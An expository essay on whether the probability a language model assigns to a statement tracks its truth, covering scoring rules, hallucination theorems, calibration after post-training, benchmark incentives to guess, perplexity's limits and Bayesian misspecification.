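Lopez-Paz cites the fiction-machine thesis to support his own claims that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Here "likelihood" means the probability that a trained model gives to a statement, not the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data.

He argues that likelihood is not necessary because improbable things happen every day. People win the lottery, learn that they have a rare disease, or run into an old acquaintance on the way to work. In his view, a model optimised solely for likelihood will discount such events and favour generic continuations over "sharp, improbable truths".

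In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, a forecaster who gives each ticket a one in ten million chance of winning is right, and she is still right after one has won. She goes wrong only if she has to answer yes or no for each ticket and always gives the more probable answer, because she then says no to every ticket and misses the winner in every draw. The objection therefore counts against always choosing the most probable answer, but not against beliefs that come in degrees.

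Evidence can also make an improbable claim probable. Suppose that a newspaper misprints the winning number once in a thousand draws, and that all wrong numbers are equally likely to appear. If the paper prints a particular ticket's number, that report is almost ten billion times as likely if the ticket won as if it lost. This turns odds of ten million to one against the ticket into odds of 999 to 1 in its favour. A good model with the newspaper report in its context would likewise give the winning number a high probability.

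A program that always chooses the most probable option can also generate text that is unlike its source. For the source described earlier, which emits "yes" nine times in ten, the most probable run of a hundred answers is a hundred yeses. The source produces that run only about once in 38,000 attempts, but a program that always prints the likelier answer produces it every time. If the program instead draws at random from the model's probabilities, it prints about ten noes in a hundred, as the source does. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, note that programs often favour high-probability continuations. They call the region of familiar continuations that reinforce one another the "modal basin", and argue that reasoning inside it tends to reproduce the standard answer rather than the best-supported one.

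Drawing an answer at random does not help someone who needs one answer to one question. If a disease affects one in a thousand patients, a program that has no information about them and diagnoses one in a thousand at random will get the total about right but name the wrong people. To find the patients who are ill, it needs information that sets them apart, such as a test result.

### When most writers are wrong

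Lopez-Paz argues that likelihood is not sufficient because a lie repeated a million times in the training texts becomes highly probable but remains false. He imagines a corpus that endlessly repeats that the capital of France is Berlin. A model trained on it becomes more likely to answer "Berlin", which he says is exactly what it should do under maximum likelihood.

A less extreme case shows where the error lies. Suppose that 1,000 texts answer some question, that 700 of the writers give a false answer, A, and that 300 give the true answer, B. If a model gives A a probability of q and B a probability of 1 − q, its average log-loss on these answers is

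−0.7 log q − 0.3 log (1 − q)

Because log-loss is a proper score, the expected loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.611. A model that gives the false answer a probability of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.950, and one that gives it 0.01, as a well-informed person might, has an expected loss of 3.23. On 1,000 texts, the log-likelihood of the 0.7 model is 339 nats higher than that of the 0.3 model, and more text from the same source widens the gap.

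The best-fitting model matches the source of the texts exactly, so the KL divergence from the source to the model is zero. If more texts were drawn from that source, 70% of them would contain A, as the model predicts. But A is false, so a program that samples from the model will output a falsehood 70% of the time. A program that always picks the most probable answer will output A every time, raising the error rate from 70% to 100%.

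The error comes in when somebody reads the 0.7 as the probability that A is true. It is the probability that the next writer will say A. To get from one to the other, we need an account of how writers come to say what they say. Imagine that we do not know the right answer and have ten texts, seven for A and three for B:

- If the writers worked independently and each is right 80% of the time, the texts favour A by 4⁴, or 256 to 1.
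- If seven writers copied one article and three copied another, and the authors of the two articles are each right 80% of the time, there are really only two witnesses. They contradict each other, and the evidence favours neither answer.
- If A is the sort of thing that 95% of writers would say if it were true and 70% would say even if it were false, the texts favour B by about 25 to 1.

In all of these cases, the best-fitting model of what writers say gives A a probability of 0.7. The calculations also use likelihoods, but they compare hypotheses about the answer, given assumptions about the writers, whereas pretraining compares hypotheses about text.

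Lopez-Paz calls the reliance on likelihood as the main proxy for truth a "category error". This criticism is fair when someone reads a model's probability for a sentence as the probability that the sentence is true. It doesn't apply to using likelihood to weigh evidence, and Lopez-Paz grants that maximum likelihood is a valid way to acquire fluency and broad knowledge. He also says that "Paris is the capital of France" is probable because it is true. If so, how often a claim appears in text is usually some evidence that it is true, but it misleads when something else, such as propaganda or copying, determines what people write. He would rather judge a claim by whether it stays the same across many independent sources.

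### Sources and context

Writers who are wrong often differ in recognisable ways from writers who are right. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 texts are textbooks and 750 are forum posts, and the false answer appears in 10 of the textbooks and 690 of the posts. A model that gives the false answer a probability of 4% in a textbook and 92% in a forum post has an average loss of 0.251, whereas a model that ignores the difference can't get its loss below 0.611. Maximum likelihood therefore favours a model that has learned which kinds of text tend to give which answer. A user whose prompt reads like a textbook will usually get the true answer, even though most of the corpus gives the false one.

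*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models as reliable transmitters that are only as good as their data and reproduce its errors. This is too simple if a model can tell its sources apart, because it can then selectively pass on the better ones. But learning to distinguish textbooks from forum posts would reduce the loss by exactly as much if the textbooks were wrong and the forum posts right. The reduction depends on how much the two groups differ, not on which is reliable. The user can choose the context, or the model can pick up cues about reliability from texts in which people criticise or correct one another, but those texts are also testimony.

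Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, tested how well models recognise unreliable sources. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B text from the homepages of 2,302 news outlets and compared the models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, an agency that rates the reliability of news sites. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated a third of these unreliable, and all three models made this mistake much more often with right-leaning outlets than with others. The keywords the models gave as reasons included "neutral tone" and "sensationalism", which describe style more than accuracy, so an outlet that published falsehoods in sober prose might well be rated reliable. These models date from 2024, and later ones may do better. But a model that can identify an unreliable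 outlet on request may still not discount that outlet when answering a question about something else.

If the textbooks and the forum posts both contain the falsehood 70% of the time, choosing between them does not help. Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing a model's answers under different prompts can reveal the effects of framing, but exposing errors that run through the whole corpus requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Chang and Chang recommend assigning a model an adversarial role, which can bring out coherent arguments that it would otherwise rarely produce. But they warn that agreement among one model's repeated answers may be "a property of the basin, not of the world".

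### Readers who take fluency for knowledge

Chatbot users see a finished answer in good prose and rarely see any probabilities. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation. Loru and colleagues had introduced the term in a later version of their study, which involved six models and groups of human evaluators, according to Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns a single answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that chatbot users can then feel that they know something without having judged anything.

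Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw on psychological experiments to explain why readers are susceptible. People take ease of reading as a sign of accuracy, even when experimenters have artificially made the text easier to read. Jurors in a mock trial found confident witnesses more credible and more expert than hesitant ones. In another experiment, participants trusted a highly confident eyewitness to an accident more than a cautious one, and began to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. The witness experiments involved human speakers, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues report no experiment of their own with chatbot users.

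Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied people judging chatbot answers. Over three rounds, as the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible. They also often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. However, the researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. A more direct test would show people the same wrong answer in fluent and in clumsy wording.

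Some of the strongest claims about Epistemia rest on argument alone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that it arises from the architecture of language models. They argue that these models distinguish only between more and less probable continuations, so an output is grounded only when the probabilities match the facts by chance. "By chance" is hard to defend in cases like Paris, where the probabilities match the facts because the writers knew them. Chang and Chang are also critics, but they accept evidence that trained models contain representations resembling a model of the world. They claim only that the training objective neither requires an understanding of causes nor shows that a model has one, which is easier to defend.

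Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that Epistemia persists when the answers are accurate. Nozick's standard partly supports this, because a reader who accepts every fluent answer would have accepted a fluent falsehood too. But people also trust thermometers without checking them, and their beliefs about the temperature track the truth as long as the thermometers do. Likewise, if a model would have given a different answer had the claim been false, a reader who simply believes the model meets the variation condition. How risky her trust is then depends on the model's errors. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry that a single interface may displace peer review, second opinions and the other checks by which a society finds its mistakes, a concern that doesn't depend on the model's errors.

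*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that plausibility is indispensable to many kinds of inquiry, because inquirers have to work with hypotheses that later evidence may overturn. It places the fault in interfaces that present a plausible continuation as a final result and hide the uncertainty and disagreement behind it. On this account, the historian's imagined battle and the invented citation can come from the same process, and what matters is whether anyone then checks the archive or the library catalogue.

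## What is proved and measured about false output

The critics' clearest examples involve invented or wrong texts. Suppose instead that every training text were true. A model that matched the source exactly would never output a falsehood, and neither would one that only repeated its training texts. Real models fall between these cases because they learn from a finite sample and must assign probabilities to strings outside it. Mathematicians have proved that such models will produce falsehoods under certain conditions, and experimenters have measured how far the models' probabilities can be trusted.

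### Omission costs more than invention

A model's log-loss is infinite if it gives zero probability to a string the source produces, but increases far less if it gives some probability to strings the source never produces. Suppose a model puts 95% of its probability on the strings the source produces, in the right proportions, and the other 5% on strings the source never produces. Each real string gets 0.95 times its true probability, so the extra loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats per string. If the strings are 100 tokens long, the extra loss is only 0.0005 nats per token, even though one in twenty of the model's outputs is a string the source would never produce.

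A model that is too simple for its data often has to make one of these mistakes. Suppose the data come in equal numbers from two bell curves with a variance of 1, centred at −3 and 3, and a statistician fits a single bell curve to them. Maximum likelihood selects the curve with the same mean (0) and variance (10) as the data. This curve peaks at 0, where there are hardly any data, with a density of 0.126, about 28 times the true density of 0.0044. About 25% of the numbers drawn from the fitted curve lie between −1 and 1, compared with 2.3% of the real data.

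Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argues that maximum likelihood is therefore the wrong objective for producing natural-looking samples. A person who looks at a sample notices whether it would be improbable in the real world. Huszár models this judgement with the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model Q to the source P, which is large if the model produces things the source rarely does. The two directions rank the candidate curves differently:

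| Fitted curve | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The reversed divergence favours a curve that covers one cluster and ignores the other. Huszár notes that both directions recover the true source if the model class is flexible enough and there are enough data. But the reversed divergence is impractical to train on, because engineers know the source only through samples. If they treated every string outside the sample as impossible, the divergence would be infinite for any model that produced a new string. As a workable compromise, he proposes a form of adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated samples from real ones.

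Minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), would not make output true either. If a model can give only one answer to the question that 70% of writers answer wrongly, KL(Q‖P) is 0.36 for the false answer and 1.20 for the true one.

Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, explains why rejecting bad samples by their probability under a good model fails even for realism, by which he means looking like a sample from a given source. Very probable outputs can be unrealistic, as the run of a hundred yeses showed. A common remedy is to require that an output be about as probable as the source's outputs usually are. But every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has the same probability, so a hundred heads in a row passes this test just as an ordinary mixture of heads and tails does.

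Theis argues that these tests use the probability of the sample given the source, when the question is how probable the source is given the sample, the same problem as with the positive medical test. His own measure is −log₂ P(x) minus the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. For a hundred heads, the first term is 100 and the program is very short, so the difference is large and the sequence looks suspicious. For an ordinary sequence, the program is about as long as the sequence, so the difference is close to zero. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Theis offers the measure as a standard for understanding practical methods. A wrong birthday in the usual format would pass even a perfect test of realism.

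### Why a model trained only on truths still errs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that fitting a model to error-free text can still lead to errors. They do this by turning the language model into a classifier. Take a finite set of plausible strings and divide it into valid strings, V, and errors, E. The training source produces only valid strings. An examiner tosses a coin and shows the classifier either a string from that source or an error picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a string as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

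error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. The examiner shows each of these with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model outputs it with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

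Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid strings that it rejects. If these make up a share m of the source's output, the examiner shows them with probability m/2. If strings below the threshold also make up a share m of the model's output, most of that share must be errors, because there are at most |V| valid strings and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. This explains the correction |V|/|E|. The other correction, δ, allows for any difference in how often the model and the source produce strings below the threshold.

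Suppose the valid strings state the birthdays of 1,000 people in a fixed format, and the source produces each of them equally often. A model has learned the names and the format but none of the dates. It gives all 365,000 possible statements the same probability, which is just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier rejects everything and misclassifies half of the strings the examiner shows. With a misclassification rate of 50%, δ at zero and |V|/|E| at 1/364, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

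The quantity δ measures calibration, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives rain a 70% chance. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make δ small. If strings above the threshold make up 60% of the source's output and 70% of the model's, scaling their probabilities down to a total of 60% would reduce the average loss by about 0.02 nats. δ is the slope of the loss under this kind of rescaling, so a model with a nonzero δ has not reached a minimum.

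A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training texts rarely contain that phrase, its δ is close to 1 and it fits them very badly. The model with no information about birthdays is calibrated, and the probabilities it assigns to the 365 dates accurately reflect its uncertainty. The falsehood arises when a program draws one of those dates and prints it without indicating that uncertainty.

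### Facts seen once

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026; the *Nature* version of the work) gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, for example in a single obituary, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The rule relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only member of their species in her notebook. If we remove one record at random and treat it as her next sighting, it is a new species in 20 cases out of 100. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts occur once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the source will concern people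 who don't appear in the model's training data. A calibrated model will answer at the same rate as the source, and its guesses about these people will nearly always be wrong.

The theorem behind the rule assumes that the facts follow no pattern, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The bound is the 20% minus several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 log N)/√N for N training examples. With 10,000 examples, this correction alone is 0.90, so the bound is worthless. With 100 million, all the corrections for a calibrated model add up to about 0.02, so the bound is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate would be about 20% with that much data, so the bound can't be raised much. They report that experiments by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns largely corroborate the relationship.

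Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training texts would not solve the problem. The theorem already allows for texts in which some writers say "I don't know", and a calibrated model will output this about as often as they write it. But people write it when they themselves don't know. An obituary writer had the records and stated the date confidently, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a date too, even when it can't determine the correct one.

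Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods are avoidable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. They also accept that rare facts do not explain every falsehood. Models often invent references even though most publications are mentioned in many places, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. A model can also be too simple for its task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, cannot tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun that determines the answer came earlier in the sentence. If both endings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

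These results depend heavily on an assumption about the source. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 framework, a fact is any statement the document source can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it outputs a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The later papers separate valid strings from errors, but assume that the training source produces no errors. They predict higher error rates when it does.

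### Producing valid strings without identifying the language

False output is easier to avoid when there is a pattern to learn. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game in which an adversary picks a language, defined as an infinite set of strings, from a list that the learner knows. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time in any order, and the learner has to produce new strings from the same language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every countable list there is a learner that, after some finite time, produces only valid new strings.

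This is surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that for most families of languages no learner can reliably find out which one the adversary has picked. An example with sets of whole numbers shows how both results can hold. The list contains the set of all whole numbers and, for each odd number n, the set of all numbers up to n plus all even numbers. The adversary counts 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "all whole numbers", say at 9. He then shows only even numbers until the learner switches to "everything up to 9 plus the even numbers". Then he fills in the missing odd numbers until the learner switches back, and he can repeat this forever. Either the learner never stops switching, or it settles on the wrong answer for some language on the list. But it can still easily produce valid numbers, because every set on the list contains all the even numbers and the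 learner can always name one that has not yet appeared.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner can fail if it uses the first language on a list that fits the examples. If "all whole numbers" comes first, no example will ever contradict it, and the learner may keep naming numbers outside the true language. The hypothesis is realizable but false. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this. Their learner builds a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it, and takes new strings from the smallest one it has reached. Eventually the true language joins the chain, and new strings then belong to the true language because every later language in the chain is a subset of it.

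The learner gives up breadth for this safety. If the adversary has picked the set of all whole numbers, the learner that names only even numbers never makes a mistake, but it never produces half of the valid answers. A learner that also tried to cover the odd numbers would be open to the adversary's trick again. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether such a trade-off is necessary. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that later work settled the question for a large family of language models. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

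Maximum likelihood pushes a model towards breadth because the penalty for omissions is infinite. The model has to give odd numbers some probability even though they may be invalid. The theorem shows that a learner can avoid invalid output if it can do without breadth, but gives no bound on how long this takes when the list is infinite. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* notes that, for a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an algorithm for which the number of distinct examples needed depends only on the list.

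### Calibration before and after post-training

Kalai and colleagues' bound applies to calibrated models, so its practical importance depends on how well calibrated language models are. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group a model's answers by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the differences. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, its ECE is 0.20.

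*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examines whether calibration on tokens extends to the meaning of whole answers. The researchers sampled several responses to each question and used another language model to reduce each response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the tested model's confidence. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

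Nakkiran and colleagues explain this in the same way as Kalai and colleagues explain a small δ. If a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its most probable answers would reduce the loss, and pretraining should find this easy improvement. The model can make the adjustment only if it can predict how likely it is to give each answer. When it reasons step by step, this prediction may not be possible until the reasoning is finished, and the base models were no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned this way. The researchers proved that calibration is equivalent to the absence of a certain kind of easy improvement. They assume that pretraining finds all such improvements, but consider this a weak assumption.

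These tests compare a model's confidence with an answer key, so the results also depend on how accurate its sources are. On the question that 70% of writers answer wrongly, a perfectly fitted model would be 70% confident in a false answer. Good calibration on a set of questions suggests that such cases are rare in the set or that questions with the opposite pattern balance them out.

Companies do not usually offer the public a base model. In post-training, engineers turn it into an assistant, often by instruction tuning, which trains it on examples of requests and good responses, and by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Most measurements show that calibration deteriorates:

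- *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points after tuning and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the chat format that users see added another 2.7 points to the ECE.
- *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results on three benchmarks. The ECE of Llama-3.1-8B rose from between 0.03 and 0.06 to between 0.19 and 0.32, and that of Gemma-3-12B from between 0.02 and 0.05 to between 0.33 and 0.60. Gemma's accuracy improved on one benchmark and fell slightly on the other two.
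- Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of the response styles they tested.

*Resisting Correction* (2026) reports the opposite, a fall in ECE from 0.65 to 0.28 after RLHF. Its base model is far worse calibrated than those in the other studies, which suggests that ECE depends heavily on how confidence is elicited.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a related ability, drawing random answers with stated probabilities. Tuning increased the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the answers by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The Mistral model had not gone through RLHF, so RLHF cannot be the only cause. The base models were also poor samplers, and all of them failed when choosing among five options.

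Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a model has to give up calibration to avoid errors on facts it cannot infer from its training texts. But only some departures from calibration reduce errors. A model makes fewer errors if it answers "I don't know" to questions about obscure birthdays, which moves it away from the distribution of its training texts. Assigning 95% confidence to a guess also moves it away from that distribution, but doesn't make it more accurate. The rise in ECE after instruction tuning looks mostly like this kind of overconfidence.

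### Tests that reward guessing

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the deterioration partly to developers optimising what they measure and seldom measuring calibration. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about abstention. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with even a 1% chance of being right gets a higher expected score by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

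A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining a better choice than guessing. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and an abstention scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points with an 80% chance of being right, and −0.6 points with a 60% chance. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question itself, so that the model can adjust to it, and call such questions "open rubric".

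They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four frontier models of late 2025. To reduce errors, each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. In the standard version of the test, which does not mention scoring, the percentages of correct and wrong answers changed as follows (the wrong answers follow from the difference between two published scores):

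| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and more than two thirds of the four models' errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. When the question included a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, the check improved every model's score. When the question included an instruction to guess in any case, the models used the second attempt to pick the better answer, and accuracy rose by one or two points. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have scored higher by never answering.

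The experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule can decide whether a method for reducing errors looks worthwhile. It does not show how much of the models' guessing comes from past use of accuracy scores, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different rules. The penalties also require an answer key, so they add a check for correctness that likelihood does not include.

### Low perplexity with wrong answers

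When researchers have no answer key, they often compare language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss. It equals 1 if a model gives a probability of 1 to every token that comes next. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have a perplexity close to 1 on a text that it gets wrong, and that choosing the model with the lowest perplexity can mean choosing a less accurate one.

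Their proof concerns how a broad class of Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, copies strings of zeros and ones. Changing a tiny fraction of a long input hardly changes these models' predictions. Suppose a model confidently copies some string of any length. If we flip one bit of a long enough version, the model will still output the original string, so it fails the task by a single bit. If it gave the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.007 nats to the average over 1,000 bits. As the strings get longer, the effect on perplexity disappears.

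Veličković and colleagues tested a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B on copying a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. In both models, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply as the strings got longer, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the string too early.

Averaging over long texts is only part of the problem. Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of c, and is right in a proportion a of cases. Its average loss is

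−a log c − (1 − a) log (1 − c)

A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a loss of 0.611. One that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.929, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity. At 99% confidence, the second model would have to be right about 87% of the time to match the first model's loss. If a model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident becomes 80% confident, its loss falls from 0.551 to 0.431 even if its accuracy drops to 85%.

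This happens because log-loss is a proper score. The model with 99% confidence is badly calibrated, and someone who bets according to its probabilities will lose heavily, so perplexity ranks the models correctly for that person. Perplexity is the wrong measure for someone who only uses the model's preferred answer, because the 80% model is better for that purpose.

To see how often rankings by perplexity and by accuracy disagree in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and the accuracy score. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate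 copy had some of the worst perplexity because it was among the most confident. This was one small network on an artificial task, so how often such reversals occur in large models remains unknown.

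## What happens when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Wald's theorem assumes that some member of the model produced the data, and a Bayesian forecaster usually meets Blackwell and Dubins's condition by giving the true process a positive prior. One can therefore argue that the guarantee of truth comes from realizability, and that likelihood only selects among the hypotheses once the truth is one of them. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, point out that if the truth is not among the hypotheses, the forecaster's beliefs may stay wrong forever, and that no prior can include every possible truth.

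Realizability usually fails in practice. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, writes that statisticians' models almost never describe exactly how the data arose. More data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally do not fix misspecification. MIRI's essay on embedded agents argues that a reasoner who is part of the world cannot, even in principle, hold a complete model of it, because the model would have to include the reasoner. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which this constraint remains no matter how much capacity the agent has.

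Language models are an example, because a network of limited size has to represent the distribution of all text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) cites a proof that training on log-loss can keep errors from building up over a long sequence if the model class contains the true distribution. Under misspecification, errors can build up even in simple cases. The paper shows that this buildup is avoidable in principle, but that there is a limit to how much any computationally efficient algorithm can reduce it.

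### Where likelihood leads instead

Lowering the expected log-loss means lowering the KL divergence from the source to the model, whether or not the source is in the class. With enough independent observations, likelihood therefore favours the class member with the smallest KL divergence from the source. If the source is not in the class, economists call the parameters of this closest member "pseudo-true".

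In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk proved that if a single parameter value minimises the KL divergence, the Bayesian posterior converges to it, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) reports. The econometrician Halbert White published the best-known treatment of maximum likelihood in 1982. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended Berk's result to much larger classes. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that these theorems need more than the usual conditions.

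They also need a source stable enough that one member of the class is closest to it. Suppose a machine prints one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, and the class contains only coins with a constant rate of heads. The best-fitting rate swings between about one third and two thirds forever. At the end of each run, it favours the side that will not appear in the next run, which is twice as long.

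Even when the estimate converges to the truth, the stated uncertainty can be wrong. Suppose a hospital's daily admissions have a mean of 10 and a variance of 40, and an analyst fits a Poisson distribution, which forces the variance to equal the mean. Her estimate converges to the correct mean. But after n days her posterior variance is about 10/n, while the variance of her estimate across samples is 40/n. Her 95% intervals are therefore half as wide as they should be and contain the true mean only about 67% of the time. Collecting more data narrows the intervals but doesn't improve this coverage. Jewson gives the general result that under misspecification the posterior's spread no longer matches the sampling variation of the estimate.

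### Closest in KL, wrong on the question

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only hypotheses are that the rate is 45% or 95%. The KL divergence from the true coin is 0.045 nats to the first and 0.556 to the second. After 20 tosses, the expected log likelihood ratio corresponds to odds of about 27,000 to 1 for the 45% hypothesis. But that hypothesis wrongly implies that tails comes up more often than heads, which the 95% hypothesis gets right.

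KL divergence also heavily penalizes a hypothesis that assigns almost no probability to events that occasionally happen, so a few outliers can determine which hypothesis is closest. Suppose 99% of an instrument's readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 1% are recording errors of exactly 100. The closest single bell curve has mean 1 and standard deviation 10. It puts only about 8% of its probability between −1 and 1, where about 68% of the readings lie.

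Sometimes the wrong assumption is directly about the quantity of interest. *Cross-validation to select Bayesian hierarchical models in phylogenetics* gives the example of estimating a population's size from its genes. If the population has been growing exponentially but the model assumes a constant size, the estimate will be highly misleading.

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) discusses a case from economics in which the data may not reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose an agency allots training places by lottery, and 40% of the winners take the course. The course raises their wages by 1,000 a year but would do nothing for the people who decline. Winners therefore earn 400 more than losers on average. A standard model assumes that the course has the same effect on everyone, so it divides 400 by 40% and returns 1,000, even though the average effect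 over the whole population is 400. The model fits the data perfectly, and a larger lottery would only make the estimate of 1,000 more precise. Its estimates minimise a squared misfit instead of KL divergence, but the difficulty is the same. Andrews and colleagues quote White's warning that an estimator's limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

### A fair coin with no fair hypothesis

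In these examples one hypothesis is clearly closest. If two are equally close, a Bayesian can become nearly certain of one falsehood and later of the other. Suppose a fair coin produces the data, and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the log-odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis, and each tail subtracts the same amount. If the two start out equally probable,

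log-odds = 0.405 × (heads − tails)

Heads and tails are equally frequent in the long run, but the difference between their counts does not stay near zero. Its standard deviation after n tosses is √n, which is 100 after 10,000 tosses. The log-odds are then typically about 40 in one direction or the other, or odds of several hundred million billion to one. In about 91% of runs, the reasoner is more than 99% certain of one of the two false hypotheses.

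The favoured hypothesis also keeps changing, because the difference between heads and tails is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1. In 10,000 tosses the lead changes about 40 times on average, but the changes are clustered, with long gaps between them. In half of all runs, heads and tails are never level during the last 5,000 tosses, so an observer would see a confident and apparently settled opinion.

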